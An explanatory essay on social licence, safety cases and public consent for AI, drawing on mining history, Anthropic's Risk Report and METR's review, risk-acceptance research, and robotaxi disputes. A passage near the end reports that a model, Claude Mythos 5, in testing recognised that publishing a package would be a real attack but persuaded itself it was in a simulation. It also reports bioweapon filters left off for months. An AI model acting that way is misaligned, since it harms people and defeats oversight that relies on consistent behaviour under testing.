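# Why safety evidence fails to win public consent for AI deployment

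## Safety, acceptance, consent and social licence: the basic ideas

An organisation that wants to use an AI system among the public has to answer whether the system is safe enough and who is entitled to decide whether to use it. Tests, incident records and expert review help a good deal with the first question but much less with the second. A surgeon's record may persuade a patient to have an operation, but the patient still has to agree to it.

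Developers often respond to resistance with more evidence of safety. This is sometimes the right response, because people do fear accidents and some of their fears are well founded. It goes wrong when developers assume that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge of it, an assumption social scientists call the deficit model. Someone can understand a system well and still object to who profits from it, or to having had no say in it.

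### The main terms

Suppose that a hospital wants an AI system to set the order in which emergency patients see a doctor.

The hospital will need a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The hospital might argue, from trials in its own emergency department, that the system misses no more urgent patients than the nurses do, provided a nurse can overrule it.

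*Acceptance* is willingness to tolerate a project, even if people don't approve of it or nobody asked them. Patients who grumble about the new system but stay in their seats accept it. *Consent* is permission from people who had the relevant information and could have refused. A patient consents if a clerk explains the system and offers a nurse's assessment as an alternative, and the patient chooses the system. *Trust* is willingness to depend on an organisation because one expects it to be competent and to act with integrity, as when a patient lets the hospital keep her records to improve the system.

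*Legitimacy* has two senses. As a belief, it is the view, among people subject to a power, that whoever holds the power does so rightfully and uses it rightfully. The nurses may follow the system's ranking because they think the hospital's board had the right to introduce it. As a moral standard, legitimacy depends on whether the board actually had that right, whatever the nurses think. If the board concealed a payment made by the vendor, the nurses might still believe the board had the right to introduce the system, but that right would be in serious doubt.

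*Distributional fairness* concerns whether the people affected share benefits, costs and risks fairly. A shorter average wait would raise a fairness problem if patients who speak little English waited longer than before. *Procedural fairness* concerns whether decision-makers listened to others, gave reasons, showed respect and allowed challenges. A board that consults its nurses only after signing the contract falls short of this, even if the contract is good.

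The distinction between acceptance and consent causes the most trouble in practice, because both can look like silence from the outside. *Social license to operate*, Glückler and Gutiérrez's critique of how mining companies and researchers use that idea, describes three situations in which silence means little. People may be afraid to object, may not know what a project will do to them, or may depend on it so heavily, as in a company town, that they see no alternative. Its example of fear is an oil contract that Venezuela's government and Chevron concluded without consulting the communities affected. Those communities did not demand to take part, in a country whose government has used police force against dissent. The hospital could unintentionally create a mild version of the second situation, since patients who don't know that software ranked them cannot complain about it.

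Stuart, Bond and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conceptualising social licence to operate* that people may also reject a project outright but lack the means to stop it. A developer that counts only disruptions will record such a project as a success.

### Where "social licence" came from

A *social licence* is continuing acceptance or approval of a project by the people it affects, beyond legal permission. The phrase became common in mining, where those people were usually the *host community*, the people living beside a project who bear its local effects.

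Accounts of how the term "social licence" originated usually begin in 1996, when a dam holding back mine waste failed at a Philippine mine belonging to the Canadian company Placer Dome. Toxic mud ran into a river and buried a village. An American opinion poll that year ranked mining last of 24 industries, behind tobacco, as Colton, Corscadden and colleagues (2016) recount in *Energy Projects, Social Licence, Public Acceptance and Regulatory Systems in Canada*. In March 1997 Jim Cooney, Placer Dome's director of international and public affairs, used the phrase at a World Bank meeting in Washington. According to Thomson (2019), in *The social license to operate*, it came up again two months later in conversations at a World Bank meeting in Quito. Cooney later explained in The Canadian Press' *How Social Licence Came To Dominate The Pipeline Debate In Canada* (2016) that he meant companies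 faced a "two-track approval process". They needed both a government permit and the support of local people whose concerns higher levels of government could not adequately address.

Cooney did not coin the term, although many papers say he did. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found it in Florence Hamrick's doctoral thesis on education, defended in November 1995, which says that colleges have "something like a social license to operate". A Shell director, John Colligan, used it in a speech in June 1996, and Don Argus, the head of National Australia Bank, used it that August. All three used it in passing, as if their audience already knew it. Henson Moore, a paper-industry executive whom papers also often credit, wrote about social licence in October 1996 but told Vanclay that he had not invented the term.

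The term "licence to operate" came before "social licence". From 1993 to 1995, Britain's Royal Society of Arts ran an inquiry called Tomorrow's Company into what makes businesses succeed over the long term. Its final report used "licence to operate" 14 times to mean public confidence in the legitimacy of a company's operations, but never defined it. Mark Goyder, who directed the inquiry, told Vanclay that he had picked up the idea in about 1992 from Bob Malpas, a former managing director at BP, who said it was often used in the extractive industries. The chemical industry used the term too. By 1993 a community team at the British company ICI stated its aim as "to protect and develop licence to operate".

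Vanclay's dated documents show that the phrase is older than Cooney's speech. The evidence for its earlier origin is weaker, because Goyder was recalling a conversation from more than thirty years earlier with a man who has since died, and nobody has found the person who added the word "social". If Goyder's memory is right, the mining industry's account credits the wrong person with inventing the phrase but gets the setting roughly right.

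Most of the early users of the term "social licence" were managers talking about a risk to their companies. Colligan listed the loss of a social licence among the indirect costs of doing business, next to damage to reputation. Goyder wrote in 1993 that a business could enhance its licence through its own initiatives and so avoid regulation. Opponents of projects later used the term to mean something stronger. David Bursey, a regulatory lawyer, told The Canadian Press in an interview about Canadian pipelines that companies "don't actually mean permission" when they talk of social licence, whereas their opponents like to think that it means consent.

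The split is less clean than Bursey suggested. In December 1996 Jerry Ellis, deputy chairman of the mining company BHP, equated a social licence with broad community consent while admitting mistakes over the Ok Tedi river in Papua New Guinea. In *Business and Society*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) likewise requires the consent of those affected and holds that a company can never award itself the licence. Heffron, Downes and colleagues (2018) went further in *The Emergence of the ‘Social Licence to Operate’ in the Extractive Industries?* and proposed turning the unwritten understanding into a contract that communities can enforce. Still, a speaker who says a project "has a social licence" may mean either that people agreed to it or that they have not stopped it, and listeners should ask which. Critics of the concept have emphasised this ambiguity.

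### Thomson and Boutilier's pyramid

The best-known attempt to structure the idea of a social licence came from consultants to the mining industry. In 2000 Susan Joyce and Ian Thomson wrote that a social licence exists when society gives a project its approval or broad acceptance, without saying whether the two were the same. Thomson and another consultant, Robert Boutilier, later separated them in a four-level pyramid model, which Colton and colleagues describe.

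At the bottom, people withhold the licence or withdraw it. Above that comes acceptance, then approval. At the top is psychological identification, which Thomson and Boutilier at first called co-ownership. Between each level and the next lies a boundary, and a project needs a particular quality to cross it:

- Legitimacy separates a withheld licence from acceptance. In this model it means conforming to established norms, whether legal, social or cultural, formal or informal.
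- Credibility separates acceptance from approval. It is the quality of being believed.
- Trust separates approval from identification. It is willingness to be vulnerable to loss through what someone else does.

In the hospital, a board that introduces its system through the proper channels and keeps its promises might win acceptance. Staff may come to approve of the system if the published error rates prove accurate and nurses can overrule the ranking in practice. Nurses who identify with the system would call it "our system" and defend it to sceptical patients.

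In this account, a safety case mostly affects credibility, because it gives people grounds to believe what the developer tells them. But credibility moves a project from acceptance to approval, and a project that breaches local norms has not reached acceptance. That would explain why excellent evidence can fail to persuade people who think the developer had no right to start. The explanation is attractive, but it relies on the order of the levels, which the consultants proposed. Colton and colleagues noted in 2016 that the pyramid had appeared mainly in industry presentations, trade articles and a handbook chapter, and that they knew of no meaningful peer review of it. Other researchers have since used surveys to build statistical models of what acceptance depends on.

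The pyramid's "legitimacy" is also narrower than the moral standard, because a company can conform to every established norm in a place where those norms are unjust.

A project's level of social licence also varies over time and from group to group, and Stuart and colleagues observe that the word "licence" wrongly suggests a single document from a single community. They draw on an older distinction from renewable energy research between acceptance of a technology in general, acceptance by local people, and acceptance in the market. The distinction carries over well to AI, since a chatbot can have hundreds of millions of users while the town beside the data centre that runs it opposes the next building. Vanclay defends the concept of social licence, but would treat it purely as a metaphor for a changing relationship and would not measure it.

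### How the idea reached AI

By 2019 Ted Hewitt, then president of Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, was writing about the boundaries of AI's social licence. Hewitt said that companies and governments cannot grant themselves this licence, and called for the informed consent of the people most affected.

Management writers soon took up the theme. Candelon, di Carlo and Mills (2021), in *AI-at-Scale Hinges on Gaining a 'Social License'*, argued that society will refuse AI applications, however responsibly developed, unless they have first earned people's trust. Their leading example was Clearview AI, an American company whose software matched faces against more than 3 billion images collected from the internet without asking the people in them. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, Clearview offered its software for contact tracing. The authors thought the technology could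 have helped, but anger at how the company had gathered its data discouraged its use, and even perfect accuracy would not have resolved that complaint.

The following year, Candelon, Charme di Carlo and Mills (2022) argued in *Why AI Needs a Social License* that businesses needed more than technical guidelines for responsible AI and must obtain society's "explicit approval". In the same month, Fortune (2022) carried a similar call for companies to earn a social licence before deployment, through social contracts with customers, investors, employees and citizens. This group is much wider and vaguer than the neighbours of a mine, so it is unclear whose refusal would count.

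Data centres put AI facilities near people's homes. *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence*, an article published by the World Economic Forum in March 2026 and written by two of its staff, Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes, defines social licence as "informal public approval" that helps an industry operate with legitimacy and long-term support. It quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on the need to earn "social permission" to consume energy. It also calls legitimacy a competitive advantage, which is close to what the Royal Society of Arts told British companies in 1995.

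"Explicit approval" requires somebody to ask and somebody to answer, but a developer can persuade itself that it has "informal public approval" because nothing has gone wrong. Vanclay warns against this inference because, although protest shows that a licence is missing, a lack of protest does not show that a community has granted one.

### Four kinds of objection

When people do object, it helps to know what they are objecting to. Most complaints about a deployment concern harm, distribution, power or procedure.

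| Objection | What it concerns | What someone at the hospital might say |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage that the system may cause | "It will miss a heart attack." |
| Distribution | Who gets the benefits and who bears the costs and risks | "Waits are shorter for everyone except people who speak little English." |
| Power | Who controls the system, and who comes to depend on them | "In five years the vendor will be running this department." |
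| Procedure | How the decision came about | "Nobody asked the nurses until the board had signed." |

Researchers on social licence usually sort such complaints by type of justice. Heffron and colleagues, for instance, list distributional, procedural, recognition and restorative justice. Power should be a separate category because a company could share its gains evenly and consult everyone, yet still control something people cannot do without.

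A safety case directly addresses only harm. A rough way to tell whether an objection is about harm is to ask whether the person would still object if the system worked perfectly and hurt nobody. The nurses would still object, but the patient worried about a missed heart attack would not.

Real disputes usually mix worries about harm with grievances about procedure. In Esquel, Argentina, residents objected to a proposed mine partly because they worried about the chemicals it would use, which the company would not be open about. They asked to see the environmental impact assessment. According to Glückler and Gutiérrez, the company and the government both refused, and the provincial government said the document was "too technical" for the community to understand. That gave residents a grievance about procedure as well, and the authorities kept pushing the project forward. In a 2003 referendum,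 81% voted against the mine. The vote had no legal force, but it stopped the project, and the province later banned open-pit mining. We can't infer from the vote how residents would have judged the evidence on the mine's safety, because the people who held that evidence had refused to share it.

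## Establishing what a safety case shows and what it leaves open

The people of Esquel never saw the evidence about their mine. The companies that build the most capable AI models now publish much of their safety evidence for outsiders to examine. But a safety case mixes findings about a system with decisions about what matters, and someone can accept all the findings and still reject the decisions.

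*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. In a safety case, as the paper describes it, engineers make one main claim, for example that a hospital's triage system is acceptably safe in its emergency department. They break this into narrower claims, such as that the system recognises heart attacks and that nurses notice when it fails, and support each with evidence such as trial results. They also state their assumptions and the setting in which the system will run. The safety case gives people reasons to believe the main claim, though new evidence can overturn it.

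Safety evidence from one setting may not hold in another. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8 airliner had already performed well in a military tanker. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the airliner's version differed in important ways, and that nobody explained the differences to the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

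AI researchers began working seriously on safety cases in 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety policies, and how the UK's AI Security Institute set up a research programme on them. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, typically rest on the argument that the model cannot do something dangerous, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try.

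### A frontier safety case taken apart

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses the catastrophic risks from the company's work. It has the parts of a safety case, though its title does not use the term. In a chapter on automated research, Anthropic worries that a model able to do research unaided could speed up a technical field so much that it upsets the balance of power within and between countries. If the model also had dangerous goals of its own, it might cause a catastrophe directly. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from being able to do this.

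METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, checked the argument. The table lists the argument's main parts beside the verdicts in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

| Part of the case | What Anthropic argued | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The risk of a catastrophe from this model automating research in any field is very low | Agrees, but largely because of other evidence |
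| Sub-claim | The model cannot fully automate AI research and is not close to doing so | Agrees |
| Main evidence | A survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because the model had outgrown most of the company's tests | Says little about the overall risk |
| Assumption | AI research would show the danger before other fields do | Probably right, but needs an argument |
| Assumption | The danger is low as long as the model cannot automate research fully | Doubtful, because partial automation could also speed up AI progress dramatically |
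| Scope | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models | Does not extend to the later Claude Mythos Preview |

The survey is the weakest part. Anthropic asked staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey could not distinguish an estimate of 1% from one of 45%. Five of the 16 participants did not initially choose "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question.

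METR accepted the conclusion anyway, based on its own tests and on months of people using the model without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. So Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but its published argument did not show that it was. This is a problem for a company that wants the public's consent, because the published argument is what the public can examine.

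### The value judgements inside the argument

Better surveys and tests could repair those faults, but they would not settle the choices Anthropic had to make before it collected any evidence, starting with which harms to assess. Its report rates four risks: sabotage by AI models, automated research, the production of known chemical and biological weapons, and the production of novel ones. Anthropic states that it considers other risks important and handles them elsewhere, but a person who fears losing a job will find nothing about that risk in these ratings.

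The list can also omit dangers of the kind it is meant to cover. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's next report, found that offensive hacking had no chapter, rating or threshold of its own, yet led to more of the changes than any other subject. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) made a related complaint about the International AI Safety Report, to which 96 experts contributed. Its long list of risks includes effects on jobs and the environment, but the contributors did not discuss whether the list was complete or how they had chosen what to include.

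Whether a risk is high or low depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic estimates how much risk its models add to what other developers already impose, and also how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The first estimate matters more to someone who thinks the other companies will carry on regardless, and the second to someone who wants them all to stop. Similarly, the hospital can compare its system with today's overworked nurses, as robotaxi companies compare their cars with human drivers. Or it can compare the system with the department it could have if it spent the money on more nurses.

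The total also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things, such as informing the world about AI and making risk-reducing practices feasible. The company ran this test on society's behalf, and society can gain overall while some of its members lose.

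Developers may not notice who the losers are. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that selected high-risk patients in the United States for additional care. Its developers used past healthcare costs to measure how ill each patient was. Black patients incur much lower costs for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias.

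Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel weapons low "with substantial uncertainty". Its summary gives no probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether "low" means one in a thousand or one in a million. Omitting probabilities is common in the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the median was 18%, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores reflect companies' written commitments, and their practice may be better or worse.

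Companies also set their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the policy behind its risk reports. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The revision may well have been an improvement, and the log makes it easy to find, but the people exposed to the risk had no vote on it. In February the company had admitted that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research now required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

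Outside checks also have limits. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed the company to veto publication of the review. Anthropic let METR publish it without redactions, and METR hopes to do without the general veto in future. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint members of the company's board, has been able to request external reviews and approve the company's choice of reviewer. This makes the checking more independent of management but does not make the reviewers answerable to the people who bear the risk.

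### An invented case of unequal risk

The hospital example shows how a true claim about overall safety can leave a complaint unanswered. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people visit the emergency department each year, and that before the hospital adopts the AI system, 50 of them die because they wait too long for treatment. The system is better than the nurses at spotting urgent cases among fluent English speakers but worse among people who speak little English.

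| Patients | Visits a year | Deaths before | Deaths after | Deaths per 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent English speakers | 90,000 | 45 | 27 | 5 before, 3 after |
| People who speak little English | 10,000 | 5 | 8 | 5 before, 8 after |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 50 | 35 | 5 before, 3.5 after |

The hospital's board announces that deaths have fallen by 30%. Patients who speak little English reply that their own risk has risen by 60%. Both figures are correct, and a larger trial would make them more precise without resolving the dispute.

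The board could answer that 15 fewer people now die each year. This is a strong reason to keep the system, and the complaint does not automatically override it. But the board has compared the system only with the old arrangement. If it used the system for fluent speakers and let nurses continue to assess everyone else, it could expect 27 deaths among fluent speakers and 5 among the others. Responding to the complaint this way would bring the total to 32, which is lower than under full deployment, and leave neither group worse off than before.

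Now suppose that the hospital cannot separate the two groups and must choose between 50 deaths and 35. Saving the most lives then conflicts with protecting the smaller group. Many people would still choose 35, and I think they'd have the stronger argument if the hospital were also working to reduce the smaller group's risk. Even so, those patients can ask why they in particular should bear the risk, what they will get in return, and why nobody consulted them, and the hospital can't answer these questions by citing the 30% figure.

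### How safe is safe enough?

Engineers have long wanted a firmer basis than opinion for deciding how much risk is tolerable. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed one in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. He assumed that society had, through trial and error, reached a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. If so, accident statistics would show what risks people accept.

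Starr measured risk as deaths per hour that a person spends exposed to an activity. To measure benefit, he used either the money an average participant spent on the activity or the amount it added to that person's income. He then compared voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, with involuntary exposures, such as the hazards of electric power. For similar benefits, people seemed to tolerate about 1,000 times as much risk when the activity was voluntary. Tolerated risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit:

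R ∝ B³

An activity with twice the benefit would carry about eight times the risk. Starr suggested that people unconsciously judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease, which is about one death per million hours of life.

Starr's method assumes that people find acceptable whatever they put up with. But someone may drive an unsafe car because they can't afford a safer one, or breathe dirty air because they can't afford to move. Vanclay warned of the same mistake with social licence, where a developer assumes a community consents because it hasn't objected. Starr's averages also hid who received the benefits and who bore the risks.

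For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues instead asked people about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. They recruited 76 participants through the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Eugene, Oregon. Some rated each item's risk to society and others rated its benefit, giving the lowest item a score of 10 and scaling the rest against it. Everyone then judged how much safer each item would have to be to reach an acceptable level of risk, or how much riskier it could become before exceeding that level. They also rated the risks on nine characteristics, including whether people take them voluntarily, understand them, can control them and dread them.

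The participants thought that most current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that existing levels are roughly acceptable. They also saw little systematic relationship between the risks of the 30 items and their benefits. But when they said what the risks ought to be, they allowed more risk where the benefit was greater and where people choose, know and control the risk. This seems to support Starr's view that people hold involuntary risks to a stricter standard.

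Seventy-six people from one civic organisation cannot represent a country, and people can tell a researcher that everything should be safer without giving anything up. The study's lasting contribution was to show that people can have consistent reasons for treating two risks with the same death rate differently, so a developer should not assume that people who do so have misunderstood the statistics. An adult who chooses to use a chatbot, for example, has accepted its risks in a way that a patient ranked by hospital software has not. Neither method produces consent, however. A survey could show the hospital's board what level of risk most patients would tolerate, but it would not mean that patients who never took part had agreed to that risk.

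### Widening the case to fairness and consent

Porter and colleagues designed an argument template, PRAISE, that would catch problems like the one at the hospital. It replaces the top claim that a system is safe with the claim that using it is ethically acceptable. They define this as meaning that the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it".

To support that claim, a developer lists who benefits from the system, who bears its remaining risks and whose freedom it restricts. The developer then compares the three lists to find unacceptable combinations. For instance, no group may bear risk without benefit, and a group that bears risk and gains very little must receive compensation. The developer also checks that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. Finally, specialists and representatives of the people affected negotiate changes until everyone can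 endorse the result without an unpalatable compromise. In the paper's imagined robotaxi service, this might mean retraining for taxi drivers who lose work and public data on whether the air has become cleaner.

The hypothetical hospital would fail this test at the first check, although a safety case that counted only total deaths would have passed. Patients who speak little English bear a greater risk and get no benefit in return, so the board would have to change the system or compensate them.

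Others have extended the template. *Ethics in conversation* (2023) applies it to AI voice agents in healthcare. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) bring this kind of ethical reasoning into the safety case itself in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, where BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". They aim to weigh safety alongside matters such as privacy and equity, connect the social and technical parts of the argument, and keep to established safety engineering practices, such as considering where a system will operate.

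A developer can credibly report how harm is distributed, such as the death rate for each group of patients, and outsiders can check the figures. It can also explain why it thinks the distribution is fair, which at least gives critics specific reasons to challenge. But the developer has an interest in concluding that it is fair. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports that experts disagree about the value of safety cases, and warns that setting out to build "an argument for safety" may encourage motivated reasoning. The danger is greater with fairness, because no accident will prove the developer wrong. Porter and colleagues recommend including the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, in the discussion. That helps, although a developer that picks the representatives and the ethicist keeps much of the control.

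Consent is even harder to establish. Porter and colleagues explain that their test requires only that no objection would be reasonable, so a system can pass even if some people do object. This is a serious moral standard, with roots in the work of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, but it differs from consent, which requires asking people even when they have no good reason to refuse.

The template includes a step for actual consent, in which people should be informed and able to agree or opt out. Where this is not feasible, Porter and colleagues think it acceptable for trusted and trustworthy regulators to consent on people's behalf. Something like this may be unavoidable for a pedestrian who crosses the road in front of a robotaxi. But the permission then comes from the regulator, and its moral force depends on the regulator's right to give it. No argument from a developer can replace the consent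 of people it never asked, though the developer can document consent by recording whom it asked, what it told them, how many refused and what happened to those who did.

### Why safety evidence still matters

A developer might reasonably reply that a system that kills people is bad even if it is fair and popular. Consent also depends on safety evidence, because nobody can give informed permission for a risk that the developer has misjudged or concealed. That evidence is far from complete for frontier AI.

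One problem is that the methods are immature. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) rated 16 arguments that a developer might use to show that an advanced system is safe. The ratings covered how practical each argument was, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. No argument got the top rating on all three. Kroll and colleagues add that good test results for a model are necessary but don't establish that the whole system is safe, because accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended.

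Safeguards can also fail to run. In February 2026 Anthropic listed real-time filters among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. In August it disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same report downgraded the safety verdict the company had given itself in February.

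Safety testing went wrong that year. The office of US Rep. Casar noted in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the earliest of several incidents in the company's tests occurred in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began looking through its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a certain package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Someone who refuses to consent to a frontier system because it might do serious harm may therefore have understood the safety evidence correctly.

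## A test case: robotaxis with strong safety records and contested permission

Robotaxis, which drive themselves with nobody at the wheel, are a better test of whether good safety evidence wins consent than frontier AI, where much of the evidence is still weak. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since built up a crash record that outsiders can partly check. That record is strong, but it hasn't been enough to win permission everywhere. In 2026 the governors of New York and Massachusetts both dropped plans to let robotaxis in, and most of Minneapolis's city council voted to require a human driver in every one.

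### What the crash figures compare

Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, they were involved in 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, and 82% fewer that caused any injury. These figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. In September Waymo updated the distance to about 270 million miles, and its latest figure for the most serious crashes is 95% fewer.

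To get these percentages, Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. It then uses police records to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people fail to report about 32% of them to the police. It doesn't adjust the rate for the most serious crashes in this way, so the comparison may slightly understate Waymo's advantage.

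The 95% figure is based on few crashes. Waymo puts the reduction at 55, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes and its cars had about 3. Three more Waymo crashes would lower the reduction to about 90%, which is still very large. But there are too few crashes to conclude much about deaths alone.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers started with the reports that Waymo and other companies sent to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report scrapes that most drivers would never mention, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. A crash counted if an airbag went off, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22%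 of 736 crashes met this standard.

That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The results for individual cities agree less well:

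| City | Waymo: injury crashes, to December 2025 | IIHS: crashes a person would report to police, 2021 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 64% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 80% fewer | 4% more |

The columns cover different crashes and years, so they need not match, and IIHS had little data from Austin. Still, one San Franciscan could hear "90% fewer" and another "35% fewer", both from sound analyses. The percentages also depend heavily on which human drivers are used for comparison. In Waymo's data, human drivers in San Francisco have nearly four times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix, while Waymo's own cars have similar rates in the two cities.

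Both analyses depend on mileage data, which Waymo discloses voluntarily. Its competitors do not disclose theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate how often their cars crash. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the current data collection system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

The evidence also covers some roads better than others. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) observed that the cars in Waymo's data keep to urban roads mapped in advance. The human benchmark that Waymo used for its data to December 2025 left out freeways, where a regulator has since found a serious problem. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from California freeways on 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent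 hazard to public safety". Three Waymos had driven into a construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo said that the construction-zone incident caused no collisions or injuries, but it took its cars off freeways in every market. This was its second halt to freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

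Crash rates also miss problems that don't involve a collision. In December 2025, Waymos blocked streets in San Francisco when a power cut put the traffic lights out. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. Other road users have to share the street with these empty cars, as they do with empty taxis.

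These gaps limit where the main result applies but do not overturn it. Two analyses, one by outsiders, found that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the city streets where Waymo operates, which is stronger safety evidence than most AI developers can offer the public.

### Permission in New York, Massachusetts and Minneapolis

New York City gave Waymo a six-month testing permit in 2025 (Khalifeh, 2026, *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City*). In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed legalising commercial robotaxi pilots in the rest of the state, but withdrew the proposal a month later after an outcry. In *New York City has defeated Waymo*, Popa (2026) blames politics for Waymo's exclusion from the city and names Mayor Zohran Mamdani, the taxi lobby and labour unions as the company's opponents.

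Waymo kept trying, and in September a group it backs began campaigning for self-driving cars in New York State, with several former officials on its roster. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) describes the group as "couched in the language of traffic safety".

In April and May 2026, Eric Paley, Massachusetts's economic development secretary, met labour leaders to discuss letting companies like Waymo operate in the state. One of the groups he met was the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026). *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback* (Bennett, 2026) reports that the labour leaders said this could reduce the number of union jobs and spread to trucking and public transport.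 Governor Maura Healey's administration then left driverless cars out of its economic development bill, and neither chamber of the legislature added them.

Paley consulted the people with the most to lose before the state made its decision, which is more than many developers do. But pedestrians whom safer cars might have protected had no union to represent them at the meeting, and the talks drew little public attention until the Boston Globe reported on them on 30 November.

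The question remains open in Massachusetts. In late November a group led by Jamey Tesler, a former state transportation secretary, urged the state to set up its oversight system before driverless cars became widespread. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Getting ahead of the driverless era in Massachusetts* (2026) reports that the group wants the Department of Transportation to lead. Waymo already had at least one car in Boston in August, with a human operator in the driver's seat.

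The dispute in Minneapolis was more public. In September four city council members proposed that every self-driving car carry a licensed driver as a "safety monitor", who would have immediate access to the controls and earn at least the minimum wage. Rogelberg (2026), in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, reports that Waymo's policy manager, Adam Lane, called this a "de facto ban". The council approved the rules on 1 October, and Longworth (2026), in *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*, reported the next day that Mayor Jacob Frey was vetoing them. CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reports that the council voted 7–5 on 15 October to override the veto, two votes short of the nine it needed.

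Although the ordinance looks like a safety measure, its supporters also said it would protect thousands of rideshare jobs. A monitor might well prevent some crashes, but would also do much the same job that the technology had removed, and paying for one could make the service pointless. Better crash figures would weaken the safety argument for monitors but not the jobs argument. Frey wanted "thoughtful regulation for safety", whereas council member Robin Wonsley spoke of both "economic and physical dangers", according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

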